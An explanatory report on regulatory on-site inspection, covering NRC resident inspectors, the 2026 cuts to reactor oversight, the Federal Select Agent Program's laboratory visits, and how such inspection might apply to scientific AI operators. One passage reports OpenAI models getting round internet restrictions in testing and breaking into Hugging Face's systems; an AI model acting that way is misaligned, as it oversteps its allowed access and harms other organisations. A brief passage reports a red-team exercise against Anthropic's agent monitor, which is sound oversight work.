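# Resident inspectors and on-site inspection of high-hazard operators, from reactors and pathogen laboratories to scientific AI

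## What is on-site inspection, and why do some licences require it?

On-site inspection enforces safety law by sending a regulator's officials to the site of a hazardous activity to check whether its operators follow the rules. Governments use it for nuclear reactors, laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens, slaughterhouses and large banks. An international agency uses it to check that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material into weapons. In 2026 it also became a subject of debate for artificial intelligence. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, report that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI developers, have promised independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have.

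Much of the relevant experience comes from two American bodies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian nuclear reactors and materials. Each reactor site has at least two resident inspectors, full-time officials with an office at the plant, according to the NRC's glossary entry *Resident Inspector*. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the US Department of Agriculture jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP), which registers and inspects laboratories holding "select agents". These are the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as the organisms that cause anthrax and smallpox. By its own count, the FSAP had 230 registered entities at the end of 2024 and carried out 196 inspections that year.

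### Licences and the trouble with self-reporting

A licence is a regulator's permission to do something that would otherwise be illegal, on conditions that the regulator sets and can enforce. Licensing and inspection differ in timing. The OECD's *Regulatory Enforcement and Inspections* (2014) notes in passing that authorities grant licences before operations start and carry out continuing supervision afterwards.

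The pathogen rules are an example of strict licensing. Under the federal regulations in the eCFR, nobody may possess a listed pathogen without a certificate of registration, apart from a few exemptions. The certificate covers one physical location, specific pathogens and specific activities, and it lapses after three years at most. The government can require an inspection before issuing it. It can also suspend or revoke the certificate, and the laboratory must then stop using the pathogen immediately. An organisation that holds such a permission is called a licensee, or a registered entity in FSAP's terms.

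All this gives the regulator leverage over applicants but does much less about people who never apply. *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting*, a summary of a government notice, reports that select agents have been found at least 100 times since 2003 in facilities not registered to hold them.

Once a licence is in force, the regulator learns most of what it knows from the licensee. This is a reasonable place to start, because the licensee understands its own plant better than any visitor and reports are cheap, but licensees can lose money by reporting problems. Congress wrote in the Federal Meat Inspection Act that bad meat can sell for less and so undercut good meat (reprinted for trainee inspectors by the US Food Safety and Inspection Service, FSIS 2019). A slaughterhouse that condemned its own diseased animals would lose stock that a less careful competitor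 was selling.

A licensee can also be honest but wrong. In March 2026 a staff member of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The exercise found several previously unknown weaknesses, according to Charnock and colleagues, so even a fully candid report by Anthropic the month before would have omitted them.

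Incident reports also come too late to prevent the incident. A pathogen laboratory must tell FSAP immediately about any theft, loss or release, but it can only do so after the event. An inspector who finds a freezer unlocked may be able to get it secured before a vial is taken.

But inspection is costly for both the regulator and the operator. The OECD advises governments that they cannot inspect everything, and that the frequency of inspections should be proportional to risk. How much inspection is enough remains a matter of judgement, even for reactors. In March 2026 the NRC voted for changes that, together with earlier and proposed ones, reduce the hours of its baseline inspection (the minimum it carries out at every operating reactor) by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*.

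But risk alone does not explain who gets inspected most. One bad carcass can harm only a limited number of people, yet American law requires an official to inspect every carcass in a slaughterhouse, while a laboratory working with anthrax is only visited occasionally. The difference probably depends partly on what inspectors have to check. Any carcass may be diseased, so a clean sample one day proves little about the next. A laboratory's locks, ventilation and staff training change more slowly, so an occasional visit has a fair chance of catching problems with them.

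### Inspection, audit and evaluation

The OECD defines inspections broadly, as any visit or check by authorised officials on products, premises, activities or documents. At a reactor or a pathogen laboratory, inspectors have legal authority to check compliance on site. They need no invitation, and a licensee that refuses them entry breaks a condition of its licence.

An audit checks records and claims against a standard. The auditor may be a private firm hired by the company it audits, and may work entirely from documents. According to Charnock and colleagues, Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers of the most capable AI models to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law.

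An evaluation tests the product. In AI, this has mostly meant that outside experts question a model before its release, through the same sort of interface that customers' software uses, and record what it can do.

Suppose a company promises to offer its chemistry model only to customers whose identity and employer it has checked. An evaluator gives the model hard chemistry problems and scores its answers, but learns nothing about the customers by doing so. An auditor reads the company's written policy on checking customers, compares it with the files the company supplies, and reports whether they agree, but can miss anything those files leave out. An inspector visits the company, picks an account from the live system, and asks who approved it and on what evidence.

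In practice these categories overlap, and inspectors spend much of their time reading records. AI companies have begun to host embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators get access similar to an employee's. These evaluators can see nearly as much as an inspector would, but unlike inspections, the assessments depend on the company's agreement.

### How inspection regimes differ

A government that decides to inspect must also decide who inspects, how long they stay, how much notice they give, what they may open or copy, and what happens after they record a departure from requirements, called a finding. Existing regimes differ widely on these points.

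| What is under inspection | Who inspects | How long they stay | Notice | What they may see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reactors | NRC staff | Permanently, at least two per site | None needed; plant staff may not announce them | Records, premises, activities, nuclear materials |
| US pathogen laboratories | FSAP staff | For a visit | None required | Any site of regulated work; related records, with copies |
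| US slaughterhouses | FSIS staff | Whenever slaughter is under way | None needed; no inspector, no slaughter | Every animal before slaughter, every carcass after |
| Largest US banks | Staff of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency | Continuously | Little meaning for staff already there | The bank's activities and management processes |
| Nuclear material worldwide | International Atomic Energy Agency | For a visit, with seals and cameras left behind | From a week down to two hours; sometimes none | Mostly agreed points in declared facilities |

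Nearly all these inspectors are public employees. Some regimes also require self-inspection. Under the pathogen regulations in the eCFR, each laboratory's Responsible Official, who answers for its compliance, must ensure that every registered room is inspected each year and that the laboratory documents and corrects any deficiencies. These routine checks are useful, but the results come from the licensee, so the doubts about self-reporting apply to them too.

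How long inspectors stay varies even within one regulator. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, keeps a continuous on-site presence at institutions with assets above $500 billion and at those with a foreign parent, according to its *Large and Global Financial Institutions*. Other national banks usually get a full on-site review every 12 to 18 months, according to the OCC's *Examinations Overview*. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has far more to inspect and few people to do it. In a brochure, it reports a core group of over 275 inspectors, more than 3,000 inspections and similar visits, and more than 14,000 days in the field, an average of four or five days a visit.

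Regulators and licensees have most reason to disagree about how much notice inspectors should give. A licensee that knows the date can have the right staff and documents ready, which saves everyone time, but it can also tidy up before inspectors arrive. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Inspection Checklist for Inspections* reproduces a rule that the program must be able to enter without prior notification. Under the standard IAEA agreement, as quoted in Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of teaching slides, inspectors must give at least 24 hours' notice for some routine inspections and a week for the rest. The slides call these visits "hardly 'surprising'". Many countries have since accepted a supplementary agreement, the Additional Protocol, under which notice is usually 24 hours and can fall to two hours when inspectors are already at a site on other business. The IAEA also makes some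 routine inspections unannounced.

Whether a day's warning undermines an inspection depends on how quickly the operator can remove the evidence. Laboratory staff can empty a freezer in an afternoon, but traces of uranium are much harder to remove, which is partly why the IAEA takes environmental samples.

The pathogen rule lets officials inspect and copy any records relating to the regulated work, which is about as broad as such rules get. With a copy of a logbook, an inspector can compare it with another document a month later and notice that the dates disagree. The NRC's equivalent, section 50.70 of its regulations (reproduced by FindLaw), lets inspectors examine records, premises, activities and nuclear materials, and gives them the same access as regular plant employees.

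IAEA inspectors have less access. Under the standard agreement, their routine inspections are limited to "strategic points", the places where they expect nuclear material to pass, and the host state may send officials to accompany them as long as those officials do not get in the way. The agency partly compensates by checking a facility's accounting and operating records against the state's reports. As the IAEA explains, anyone hiding material therefore has to keep the records and reports consistent with each other and with what is physically in the store. The seals and cameras keep working after the inspectors leave. The Additional Protocol extends access to every building on a nuclear site and to other parts of a country's fuel cycle, including uranium mines.

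The consequences of a finding are often mild. The NRC's *Palisades Nuclear Plant* (2026), a report on a plant in Michigan, opens with a fairly typical letter, dated August 31, about an inspection that finished on March 20, 2026. The letter lists two findings, both graded Green, which means very low safety significance. It gives the company 30 days to contest them and states that the whole exchange will be public. Serious departures from the rules carry much heavier sanctions. FSAP can suspend or revoke a registration, refer the case for possible fines, or notify the FBI if it suspects a crime.

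Meat inspectors stamp each carcass as passed or condemned, and the plant must destroy condemned meat for food purposes while an inspector watches. If it doesn't, the statute in the FSIS training text allows the government to withdraw its inspectors. The USDA states that a slaughterhouse cannot operate unless inspectors are present and examining each carcass, so withdrawing them closes the plant without the government first having to impose a fine or win a court case.

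The IAEA's inspectors work in sovereign states and depend on those states to let them in. A domestic regulator can take away the licence of an operator that refuses entry, but when a state refuses, the IAEA can report it to other governments and hope that they act. In June 2026, a week after Iran and the United States signed an interim accord, Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to grant inspectors access. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, answered that inspections had to happen, according to Reuters' *Iran Deal Grants Access to Nuclear Inspectors, IAEA Chief Says* (2026).

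### What is a scientific AI operator?

A scientific AI operator is a company that runs a powerful AI model for outside users. The model answers their scientific questions in text and takes no actions in the world, such as ordering chemicals or controlling laboratory equipment.

A virologist at a vaccine company might ask such a model which changes to a virus's surface protein would let the virus escape the antibodies that the current vaccine produces. The model returns a ranked list with reasons, which helps the virologist update the vaccine before such a strain appears in nature. Someone who wants to cause an epidemic could use the same list as a starting point for a virus that vaccination would not stop, and both might word the question the same way.

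So the danger comes from what a user does with the model's answers. Most of the recent interest in letting outsiders into AI companies is instead about AI agents that act by themselves. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI models that got round restrictions on internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A model that only answers questions cannot do that, but it can supply expertise. The pathogen rules control the pathogens and who may handle them. At the end of 2024, 8,902 individuals held FSAP's approval, each after a security risk assessment, the FBI's background check. Those rules work best against an attacker who lacks material and do much less against one who lacks knowledge. A good enough model could supply that knowledge, answering follow-up questions and suggesting why an experiment failed, as a patient senior colleague would.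 The user can also copy an answer without anything going missing, and the operator cannot get it back.

How much danger this adds is debatable and depends on what the user was missing. The model changes little if the answer is already in published papers, or if the user has no laboratory and no practical skill. It could change a great deal for a trained person with equipment who lacked one piece of understanding. This is a concern even if most users are harmless, because a very large number of users may include a few people like that.

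A scientific AI operator is an unusual site to inspect. A reactor's hazard is on the premises, but an inspector at an AI operator may find only offices and servers, perhaps rented ones in another state. Any harm would happen in a laboratory that the operator has never heard of. The operator does have a record of whom it let in and what they asked. Those questions arrive one at a time and any of them could be dangerous, so in that respect the operator is more like a slaughterhouse than a pathogen laboratory.

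## How do the NRC's resident inspectors work?

The NRC keeps inspectors at reactors because the hazard stays in one place. It had about 150 resident inspectors in December 2022, including some at nuclear fuel factories and construction sites, according to an NRC backgrounder. Resident inspectors do much of the agency's reactor inspection, and specialists who travel from regional offices do most of the rest.

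### From a trial at two locations to every operating site

Before there were resident inspectors, inspectors visited an operating reactor about twice a month, for two to five days at a time (Greher, Thompson and Slider, 1980, *Report to Congress on the Resident Inspector Program*). Regional inspectors spent only about a quarter of their time inspecting.

In 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, proposed basing inspectors near clusters of reactors instead. A trial ran at two locations from June 1974 to October 1976, according to *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* (Lochbaum 2014), an article for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. The inspectors spent more time on site and got to know the plants better, and the NRC saw no clear evidence that they had become less objective. But the trial was small, and an inspector who covers several plants from nearby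 has less contact with any one licensee than an inspector with a desk inside the plant.

The NRC then compared four options: the cluster arrangement, a full-time inspector at each site, inspection around the clock, and a full-time inspector plus constant monitoring of the control room. It chose the full-time inspector. It estimated that this would more than double the time inspectors spent on site and cost 30% more than the existing programme. The two round-the-clock options cost far more and did not seem to make inspectors correspondingly more useful. The NRC acknowledged that its choice carried the greatest risk to objectivity, because one inspector would deal with one licensee every day.

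President Carter asked the NRC in April 1977 to put resident inspectors at power reactors and other nuclear sites, and the commissioners approved the programme that June. Twenty inspectors started work in 1978. The target for the end of September 1979 was 49, but only 40 had arrived by then. Greher and colleagues blame the shortfall on start-up problems and the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, which pulled staff away to respond.

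The accident also made the programme much bigger. In July 1979 the commissioners approved at least two residents for most sites, partly so that inspectors could check more of the work directly and partly because having a colleague helps keep an inspector from getting too close to the licensee. There were 57 inspectors at the end of November 1979, and the plan called for 157 at 86 sites by the autumn of 1980. According to the NRC's *Task I.B.2*, staffing reached 94% of its target by December 1980. The agency did not expect to keep it much higher than that, because vacancies take time to fill. By 1981 every operating site had a resident.

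Licensees were enthusiastic about the resident inspectors. They told interviewers that it was easier to discuss technical problems with someone on site and that the public might accept nuclear power more readily, but they were unwilling to say that the residents made the plants safer.

### What the licensee has to provide

Section 50.70 of the NRC's regulations covers office space for inspectors. It suggests 250 square feet (about 23 square metres) in the site's offices, a trailer or elsewhere on site, according to the text on the legal website Chanrobles. The NRC must approve the space, and it supplies the furniture and communications equipment.

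More importantly, the licensee must give a resident inspector "immediate unfettered access", according to FindLaw's copy of the rule, once the inspector has shown identification and complied with the plant's rules on security, radiation and personal safety. Other inspectors have the same right if the NRC's regional office has named them as likely to visit.

At power reactors, the licensee must also keep its employees and contractors from telling anyone else at the plant that an inspector has arrived, unless the inspector asks them to. Otherwise, a phone call from the gatehouse would give the control room several minutes to prepare. The rule preserves some surprise even though plant staff know the inspector by sight and can guess roughly when they will be in.

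Licensees and inspectors disagreed about what the access rule meant. In 1979 a regional inspector questioned the procedures at Point Beach, a plant in Wisconsin. An NRC memorandum of May 1980 gave the agency's legal opinion that a plant could require escorts for visiting inspectors in vital, radiation and contamination areas, but had to let them go elsewhere alone. Resident inspectors were already walking around without escorts and fetching documents for themselves. This freedom matters because an inspector who has to wait for an escort cannot turn up unexpectedly.

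### A working week

A resident's week might begin in the control room, where the inspector reads the logbook, watches the operators carry out procedures, and checks that the plant is within the operating limits set by its licence. At other times the inspector walks through the plant and checks the condition of the equipment.

On these walks, inspectors pay particular attention to whether emergency systems are lined up properly. A standby cooling system, for example, needs the right valves open and the right switches closed. The system normally sits idle, so a valve in the wrong position can go unnoticed until the system is needed.

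Later in the week the licensee might run a surveillance test, starting a standby pump to show that it works. NRC instructions written after Three Mile Island had inspectors check that the test instruments were calibrated and that staff followed the approved procedure. Inspectors also checked that staff returned the equipment to service afterwards, because a pump left disconnected makes the plant less safe even if the test succeeded.

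When inspectors check maintenance work, they look for problems such as the wrong lubricant, unqualified parts or badly tightened seals around valves. They also look inside electrical panels for jumpers, temporary wires that bypass part of a circuit, and check them against the plant's records of which jumpers staff have removed. Someone who only read the records could not tell that a jumper recorded as removed was still there.

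Each plant has a corrective action programme, in which staff record faults and what they did about them. Residents spend much of their remaining time reading these entries and following some of them up. According to the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), inspectors recorded 972 findings over ten years under the procedure that covers this work, more than under any other. Twelve of them ranked above the lowest grade of seriousness, and none of those twelve came from the large team inspection that was held every two years.

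Residents also work some nights and weekends, hear safety concerns from plant employees, and make the NRC's first assessment when something goes wrong. Their results appear in public reports every quarter, according to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Program*.

Resident inspectors cannot look at everything, so each inspection procedure sets a minimum and maximum number of samples. The fire protection procedure, for example, used to call for 16 to 24. Within those limits, inspectors have some choice about where to look, and knowing the plant helps them choose.

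One or two resident inspectors cannot know every technical field, a problem Congress raised when the programme was new. Specialists from the regional offices therefore inspect engineering, radiation protection, emergency planning, operator training and security. Every four years until 2026, each site had one comprehensive engineering inspection of 490 hours and three narrower ones of 210 hours each, an average of 280 hours a year.

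Residents can ask the specialists for help between these visits, but they don't always get it quickly. Lochbaum reports a survey by the NRC's inspector general in which only 52% of residents felt that they received timely, high-quality technical support on regulatory questions, while 79% thought their continuing training was adequate.

### How a finding gets its colour

The NRC has graded plants since April 2000 under the Reactor Oversight Process, which replaced a system with a reputation for being inconsistent and subjective. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, had already urged the NRC to use risk analysis to guide its inspections in a 1985 report, *Better Inspection Management Would Improve Oversight of Operating Nuclear Plants*.

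The new process covers seven areas, called cornerstones, ranging from preventing reactor upsets to physical security. In each area, the NRC combines inspectors' findings with performance indicators, which are statistics reported by the licensee.

Suppose a resident inspector finds a valve shut on a standby cooling system because a maintenance crew forgot to reopen it. To make this a finding, the inspector has to show that the licensee fell short of a requirement or standard that it could reasonably have met. The forgotten valve clearly qualifies, but a valve that failed because of a flaw nobody could have detected would not.

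The inspector then decides whether the problem is "more than minor". The licensee must correct a minor violation, but inspectors normally leave it out of their report. The shut valve is clearly more than minor, because the cooling system could not have worked with it shut.

The NRC then estimates how much the mistake mattered, which for reactor equipment usually means how much it raised the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. Suppose that chance is 1 in 100,000 with the cooling system working and 5 in 100,000 without it. If the valve was shut for 30 days, the added risk is 4 in 100,000 multiplied by 30/365, or about 3.3 in a million, which makes the finding White. Three days would make it Green, and a year would make it Yellow.

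| Colour | Safety significance | Added yearly risk of core damage | Usual NRC response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Very low | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Baseline inspection only |
| White | Low to moderate | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | An extra inspection of the cause and the repair |
| Yellow | Substantial | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | A broader inspection, including whether the same weakness exists elsewhere |
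| Red | High | Above 1 in 10,000 | A large team's inspection of the whole plant, possibly with formal orders |

So the same mistake by the same crew can get three different colours depending on how long it lasted. This makes sense for deciding how dangerous an event was, but it is a less reliable guide to how well a plant is run. A plant with many Green findings may have a management problem that none of them reveals on its own. The risk figures also apply only to some findings. The NRC uses other criteria for security, emergency planning and radiation protection.

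Any extra inspection depends on the plant's column in a grid called the Action Matrix. A plant with nothing worse than Green is in the first column and gets only the baseline inspection. One White normally moves it to the second column, one Yellow to the third and one Red to the fourth. The NRC does not allow a plant in the fifth column to operate. For 2025, 90 of the 95 operating reactors were in the first column, according to RTO Insider's *NRC Finds Minor Violations, Elevates Oversight of 5 Reactors* (2026).

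The NRC relaxed the grid slightly in early 2026. Several White findings together no longer move a plant from the second column to the third, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' summary, *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). A White problem that the licensee finds itself no longer counts in the grid, although the NRC still checks the repair. This second change sensibly addresses one of the main weaknesses of self-reporting by giving licensees a reason to look for problems and report them.

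The line between minor and Green has caused the most argument. The NRC's regions recorded very different numbers of Green findings, and the gap peaked in 2013. It narrowed after the agency gave inspectors guidance and training in 2015.

Between 2015 and 2020, the number of Green findings that inspectors identified fell sharply. Findings revealed by visible equipment malfunctions fell much less. Some of the decline therefore came from how inspectors applied the threshold for recording a finding, and the pandemic's disruption of inspections contributed to the low point in 2020. The number of Green findings is poor evidence of whether reactors are getting safer, and the NRC's staff gave it less weight than other measures when they proposed changing the system.

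### What changed in March 2026

The staff sent their proposal to the commissioners in February 2026. Its headline figure is for a site with two pressurised water reactors, the most common American type, where it would cut annual baseline hours of direct inspection by 38%, from 2,018 to 1,245.

| Area | Hours before | Hours in the staff's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
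| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Problem reports, performance indicators and events | 327 | 165 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |

That is a drop from about 39 hours a week to 24, averaged over the year and counting both the residents and the visiting specialists. Part of the drop had already happened, because in July 2025 the NRC told its inspectors to aim for the minimum number of samples in each procedure instead of a number in the middle of the range.

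The NRC memorandum *Staff Requirements* (2026) records that the commissioners approved most of the plan on March 25, 2026 but changed two parts. The staff had proposed replacing the old engineering inspections with one 175-hour inspection every year. The commissioners changed this to every three years, or about 58 hours a year, roughly a fifth of the old level. The staff had also wanted to abolish the regular team inspection of corrective action programmes. The commissioners kept it, but with two inspectors instead of four and every three years instead of every two.

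These changes partly offset each other, but the engineering change is probably larger and would by itself lower the total to about 1,130 hours. The NRC still gave the overall cut as 38% after the vote, so the actual cut may be somewhat larger.

The plan keeps two residents at each plant but changes their work. It drops five of their procedures, including those for flood protection and plant modifications, and moves the most important checks into other procedures. This frees a net 232 hours a year. Residents are to use some of that time to help with engineering, security and emergency inspections that regional specialists used to do, and keep the rest in reserve for unplanned work.

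Inspectors will also do more of their work remotely. They will be able to complete one of the new radiation protection procedures entirely off site, because it consists almost wholly of checking documents and data, such as calculations of the public's radiation dose. The NRC has kept the inspection of hazardous work during refuelling shutdowns on site. This division seems reasonable, provided that someone at the plant occasionally checks that the instruments producing the data are accurate.

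The public will see fewer minor findings. Under the new test, inspectors will generally write up a problem only if it has had some actual impact. An unplanned shutdown or a safety system that could not have worked would count. A fault would be minor if it reduced a system's safety margin but left the system operable, or if it might have made the plant less reliable in future. The licensee still has to fix minor problems, but outsiders will find it harder to see a pattern in them.

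Security inspections changed a week later. The NRC runs mock attacks on each plant every three years to test its guards. After the current round, the licensee will run the exercise and the NRC will watch. The Union of Concerned Scientists objected in *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) that this phases out an independent test that Congress had required after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

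### The case for the cuts

The NRC's main argument is that reactors have become safer while the amount of inspection has hardly changed. Accident precursors, which are events that could have led to core damage, fell by about 60% over 25 years. Since 2020 there have been about half as many sudden reactor shutdowns a year as in 2000 to 2004, despite a slight recent rise. Findings above Green have averaged about 70% fewer a year since 2015 than before, although changes to the security thresholds explain some of that drop. Over the same period, baseline inspection hours fell by only about 7%.

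The bipartisan ADVANCE Act of 2024 also required the NRC to find improvements in its inspection programmes, and President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 directed it to reduce unnecessary burdens. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said that the changes "right-size our oversight program", according to Nuclear News' *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026). The chair of the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee welcomed the savings in staff and money at a hearing in May 2026, according to the transcript in the committee's *Hearing to Examine NRC's Proposed FY 2027 Budget* (2026).

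The safety improvements are real and quite large, so it is reasonable to ask whether 2,000 hours is still the right number. But they cannot show that 1,245 is the right number, because they happened under the heavier inspections. The staff wrote that they could not calculate exactly how many hours effective oversight needs.

The starting point for measuring the cut is also debatable. In *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, Crowell pointed out that baseline hours peaked near 2,400 a year between 2007 and 2012, and he called the staff's account of roughly constant hours somewhat misleading. The new total is a cut of almost half from that peak.

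### The objections

Some of the criticism came from inside the agency. The staff listed drawbacks, including missing hidden design problems and being slower to notice early signs of declining safety. The signatory for Region III, the NRC's Midwestern office, did not concur with the proposal. An internal objection to the new screening test accompanied the paper, but the NRC did not publish the objection. Before the vote, an NRC employee told CNN that inspectors had "found stuff the plants did not find", including some significant safety problems.

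Crowell described a staff view that the new screening test and the loss of the team inspection would together let problems grow before anyone outside the plant noticed. Public reports would include fewer faults, so more of the evidence would exist only in the licensee's corrective action programme, which the NRC would no longer send a team to check. The commissioners' decision to keep a smaller team partly addresses this objection.

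Crowell had voted for the staff's plan on the understanding that the engineering inspection would remain annual, and wanted no further reduction before a proper review. Marzano (2026), in *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014*, also defended yearly inspections. He wrote that most of their findings are Green because inspectors are looking for equipment that is close to failing but has not failed yet. According to Morgan Lewis, Nieh replied that inspectors could sample engineering work through other procedures when they needed to.

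Marzano's point is stronger. When an inspection catches a weak pump early, the finding is unremarkable and no accident follows, so the inspection looks unnecessary. Nieh may still be right that other inspections can catch the same weakness, but the residents and regional staff doing them will need enough engineering knowledge to recognise it.

Marzano supported keeping the residents, but warned that the plan gave them more subjects to cover and might leave them short of specialist support. The commissioners ordered extra training for the residents. Crowell doubted that short courses could replace specialists, and recalled that investigators of Three Mile Island had blamed the NRC partly for being too busy licensing new plants to watch the existing ones. The March decision describes the agency's focus as moving "from oversight to licensing".

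GAO's *Nuclear Power* (September 28, 2026) reports that the NRC had a net loss of about 500 employees between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement. Congress had given the agency new powers to hire people directly and pay them more, but by July 2026 the agency had used only the power to award bonuses, which it gave to 18 people. It had also repeatedly delayed a planning tool meant to show which staff it needs. The losses cover all kinds of jobs, so they don't show a shortage of residents, but they make it less certain that a resident who calls a regional office will find the right specialist there.

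Ten days earlier, Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, the senior Democrats on the two subcommittees that fund the NRC, had written to Nieh. In their letter, which the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published, they asked whether the agency had studied the combined effect of all its reforms, including 27 sets of new rules and the changes to inspection. They also asked for internal dissents, the measures the NRC will use to judge the results, and the level of performance that would make it restore a requirement it had dropped. They did not specifically challenge the cut in hours. They wanted answers within 15 days.

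The March decision orders a review of the engineering inspections after 24 months and a wider assessment of how the changes work together. A review of the whole inspection programme is due by December 2028. The commissioners noted that the staff could increase inspections again if safety declined significantly, but the decision does not set a figure for what counts as significant. Crowell had asked for indicators and example criteria by the end of 2026.

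Future changes to the oversight process may attract less attention, because the commissioners have decided that the staff will normally decide on them and inform the commissioners through notes or information papers. Some of those notes never become public, according to Morgan Lewis. A majority of commissioners can still require a vote on a particular change.

In July 2026 the NRC (2026) also proposed a broad rewrite of its rules on reactor licensing and safety oversight. The promise of two residents covers only today's large reactors, and the agency is still deciding whether to have resident inspectors for the next generation.

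## How does the Federal Select Agent Program inspect laboratories?

The Federal Select Agent Program has no resident inspectors, so its staff travel to the laboratories. Between visits, they depend on what each laboratory reports and on the records it keeps for them to read later.

Section 73.18 of the federal health regulations (42 CFR 73.18) gives inspectors the right to enter without notice and copy records. The Department of Agriculture's rules on animal and plant pathogens have the same wording. The Federal Select Agent Program has a one-page checklist for this rule alone, on which inspectors mark each clause yes, no or not applicable. A laboratory that turned inspectors away would therefore presumably get a finding for refusing entry.

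The rule allows unannounced visits but does not require them. Program officials decide how much notice to give, and even an unannounced visit normally starts with a call to the laboratory.

### Which laboratories get visited, and how often

The Federal Select Agent Program sorts its 196 inspections of 2024 by their main purpose, although one visit can serve several.

| Type | What inspectors examine | Number in 2024 |
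|---|---|---|
| Verification | The parts of a registration most likely to have problems, often including the response to earlier findings | 141 |
| Renewal | All registered rooms and documents, before the program renews a registration | 24 |
| Amendment | A proposed change that needs a visit first, such as an extra laboratory room | 15 |
| Maximum containment | Laboratories that work at the highest biosafety level | 9 |
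| New registration | An applicant's rooms and documents | 5 |
| Compliance | A registration, with a focus on compliance problems | 2 |

Renewals tend to bunch together, which would explain why there were only 24 among 230 registered entities even though a registration lasts three years at most. The program carried out 120 renewals in 2022.

Officials approve most changes without a visit. In 2024 they approved 960 amendments that needed their review, more than half of which changed work that a laboratory already had permission to do. New applicants can wait much longer. One of the seven approved in 2024 had applied in 2019.

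How often a laboratory is visited between renewals depends partly on which agency leads. The Department of Agriculture visits its laboratories every year. CDC, which leads for most laboratories, gives each of its own a complexity score. According to slides by the Federal Select Agent Program, the score reflects the laboratory's size, its compliance record and the danger of its pathogens, including whether any are "Tier 1" agents, which pose the greatest risk of deliberate misuse. It also reflects whether staff infect animals, grow pathogens in large quantities or inactivate them (kill them so that others can handle them safely). Inactivation matters because staff can send out live samples that they wrongly believe are dead, as happened with anthrax from a military laboratory in Utah.

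Laboratories at the highest biosafety level get a visit every year, and those that score 100 or more can expect the same. Any other laboratory can expect a single visit between renewals, but if it only stores pathogens, or currently has none, inspectors will probably review it remotely.

So a small university laboratory that studies one bacterium in test tubes might see an inspector every 18 months or so. This seems a sensible way to use a limited number of inspectors. Because the score includes compliance, laboratories also have some reason to follow the rules. But a problem at a low-scoring laboratory can last a long time before any outsider has a chance to see it.

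The Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), which reviews CDC's work, criticized an early draft of the scoring. *CDC Generally Met Its Inspection Goals for the Federal Select Agent Program* (2017) noted that CDC had no method for combining a laboratory's score with its history of accidents and enforcement. GAO warned the same year that inspections might miss the riskiest work.

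### An announced visit and an unannounced one

Suppose a laboratory's renewal inspection is due in late June. The program may contact the laboratory's Responsible Official as early as January to discuss dates. In May, the lead inspector and the official plan which documents the team will read, whom it will interview and roughly what it will do each day. In June, they settle the agenda, and the official arranges escorts and uploads documents to the program's online system.

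For an unannounced visit, the lead inspector contacts the Responsible Official the day before or the same day, with a draft agenda and a list of documents. When the inspectors arrive, they work out which rooms to see and who will escort them, and ask for any further documents they need.

The regulator also has to prepare for unannounced inspections. A high-containment laboratory may require visitors to have particular vaccinations or a recent tuberculosis test, and an inspector without them could not go in. Each laboratory therefore has to keep its entry requirements on file with the program, along with details such as where to park. Laboratories changed this information 34 times in 2024.

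Some inspections are hybrids, in which the team reads documents remotely and then visits the laboratory. The program always announces the remote part but may not announce the visit. If the visit is unannounced, the laboratory knows that inspectors are coming but not on which day.

Inspectors can learn different things from the two kinds of visit. With six months' notice, a laboratory can have the right people and documents ready, but it can also rewrite a plan, hold an overdue drill or send staff on training they should have had a year ago. These late fixes have some value, since the drill does take place, but they mean that inspectors see the laboratory at its best.

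Inspectors who arrive without notice see something closer to an ordinary day. They can check whether staff wear the right protective equipment and whether the freezer's contents match the inventory that morning, although the person who best understands the inventory may be on holiday. Even a call the day before gives staff time to lock a door or move a vial, but fabricating three years of consistent records would be much harder.

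### Does surprise find more?

CDC aimed to make about 30% of its inspections unannounced. HHS OIG found that the share was 9% in both 2013 and 2014 and 40% in 2015, or 19% over the three years. CDC officials explained that the regulations had changed in October 2012. They wanted to teach the new rules to as many laboratory staff as possible, and more staff attend announced visits. CDC also had no formal policy on which visits should be unannounced.

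The same review compared how many findings inspectors recorded with and without notice.

| Type of visit, 2013 to 2015 | Announced visits | Median findings | Unannounced visits | Median findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal | 262 | 13 | 11 | 22 |
| Verification | 66 | 14 | 64 | 9 |
| Compliance | 5 | 5 | 20 | 9 |
| All types | 405 | 13 | 95 | 10 |

The bottom row is misleading because CDC announced all its visits to new applicants, which had a median of 33 findings. The renewal figures support surprise visits, but they rest on only 11 visits, and CDC may have picked those laboratories because it already had doubts about them. Verification visits are the fairest comparison, since CDC made about as many announced visits as unannounced ones. The announced visits produced more findings, perhaps because inspectors had more people to question. A count of findings also treats a missing signature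 and an unlocked freezer alike, so it cannot show which kind of visit catches worse problems.

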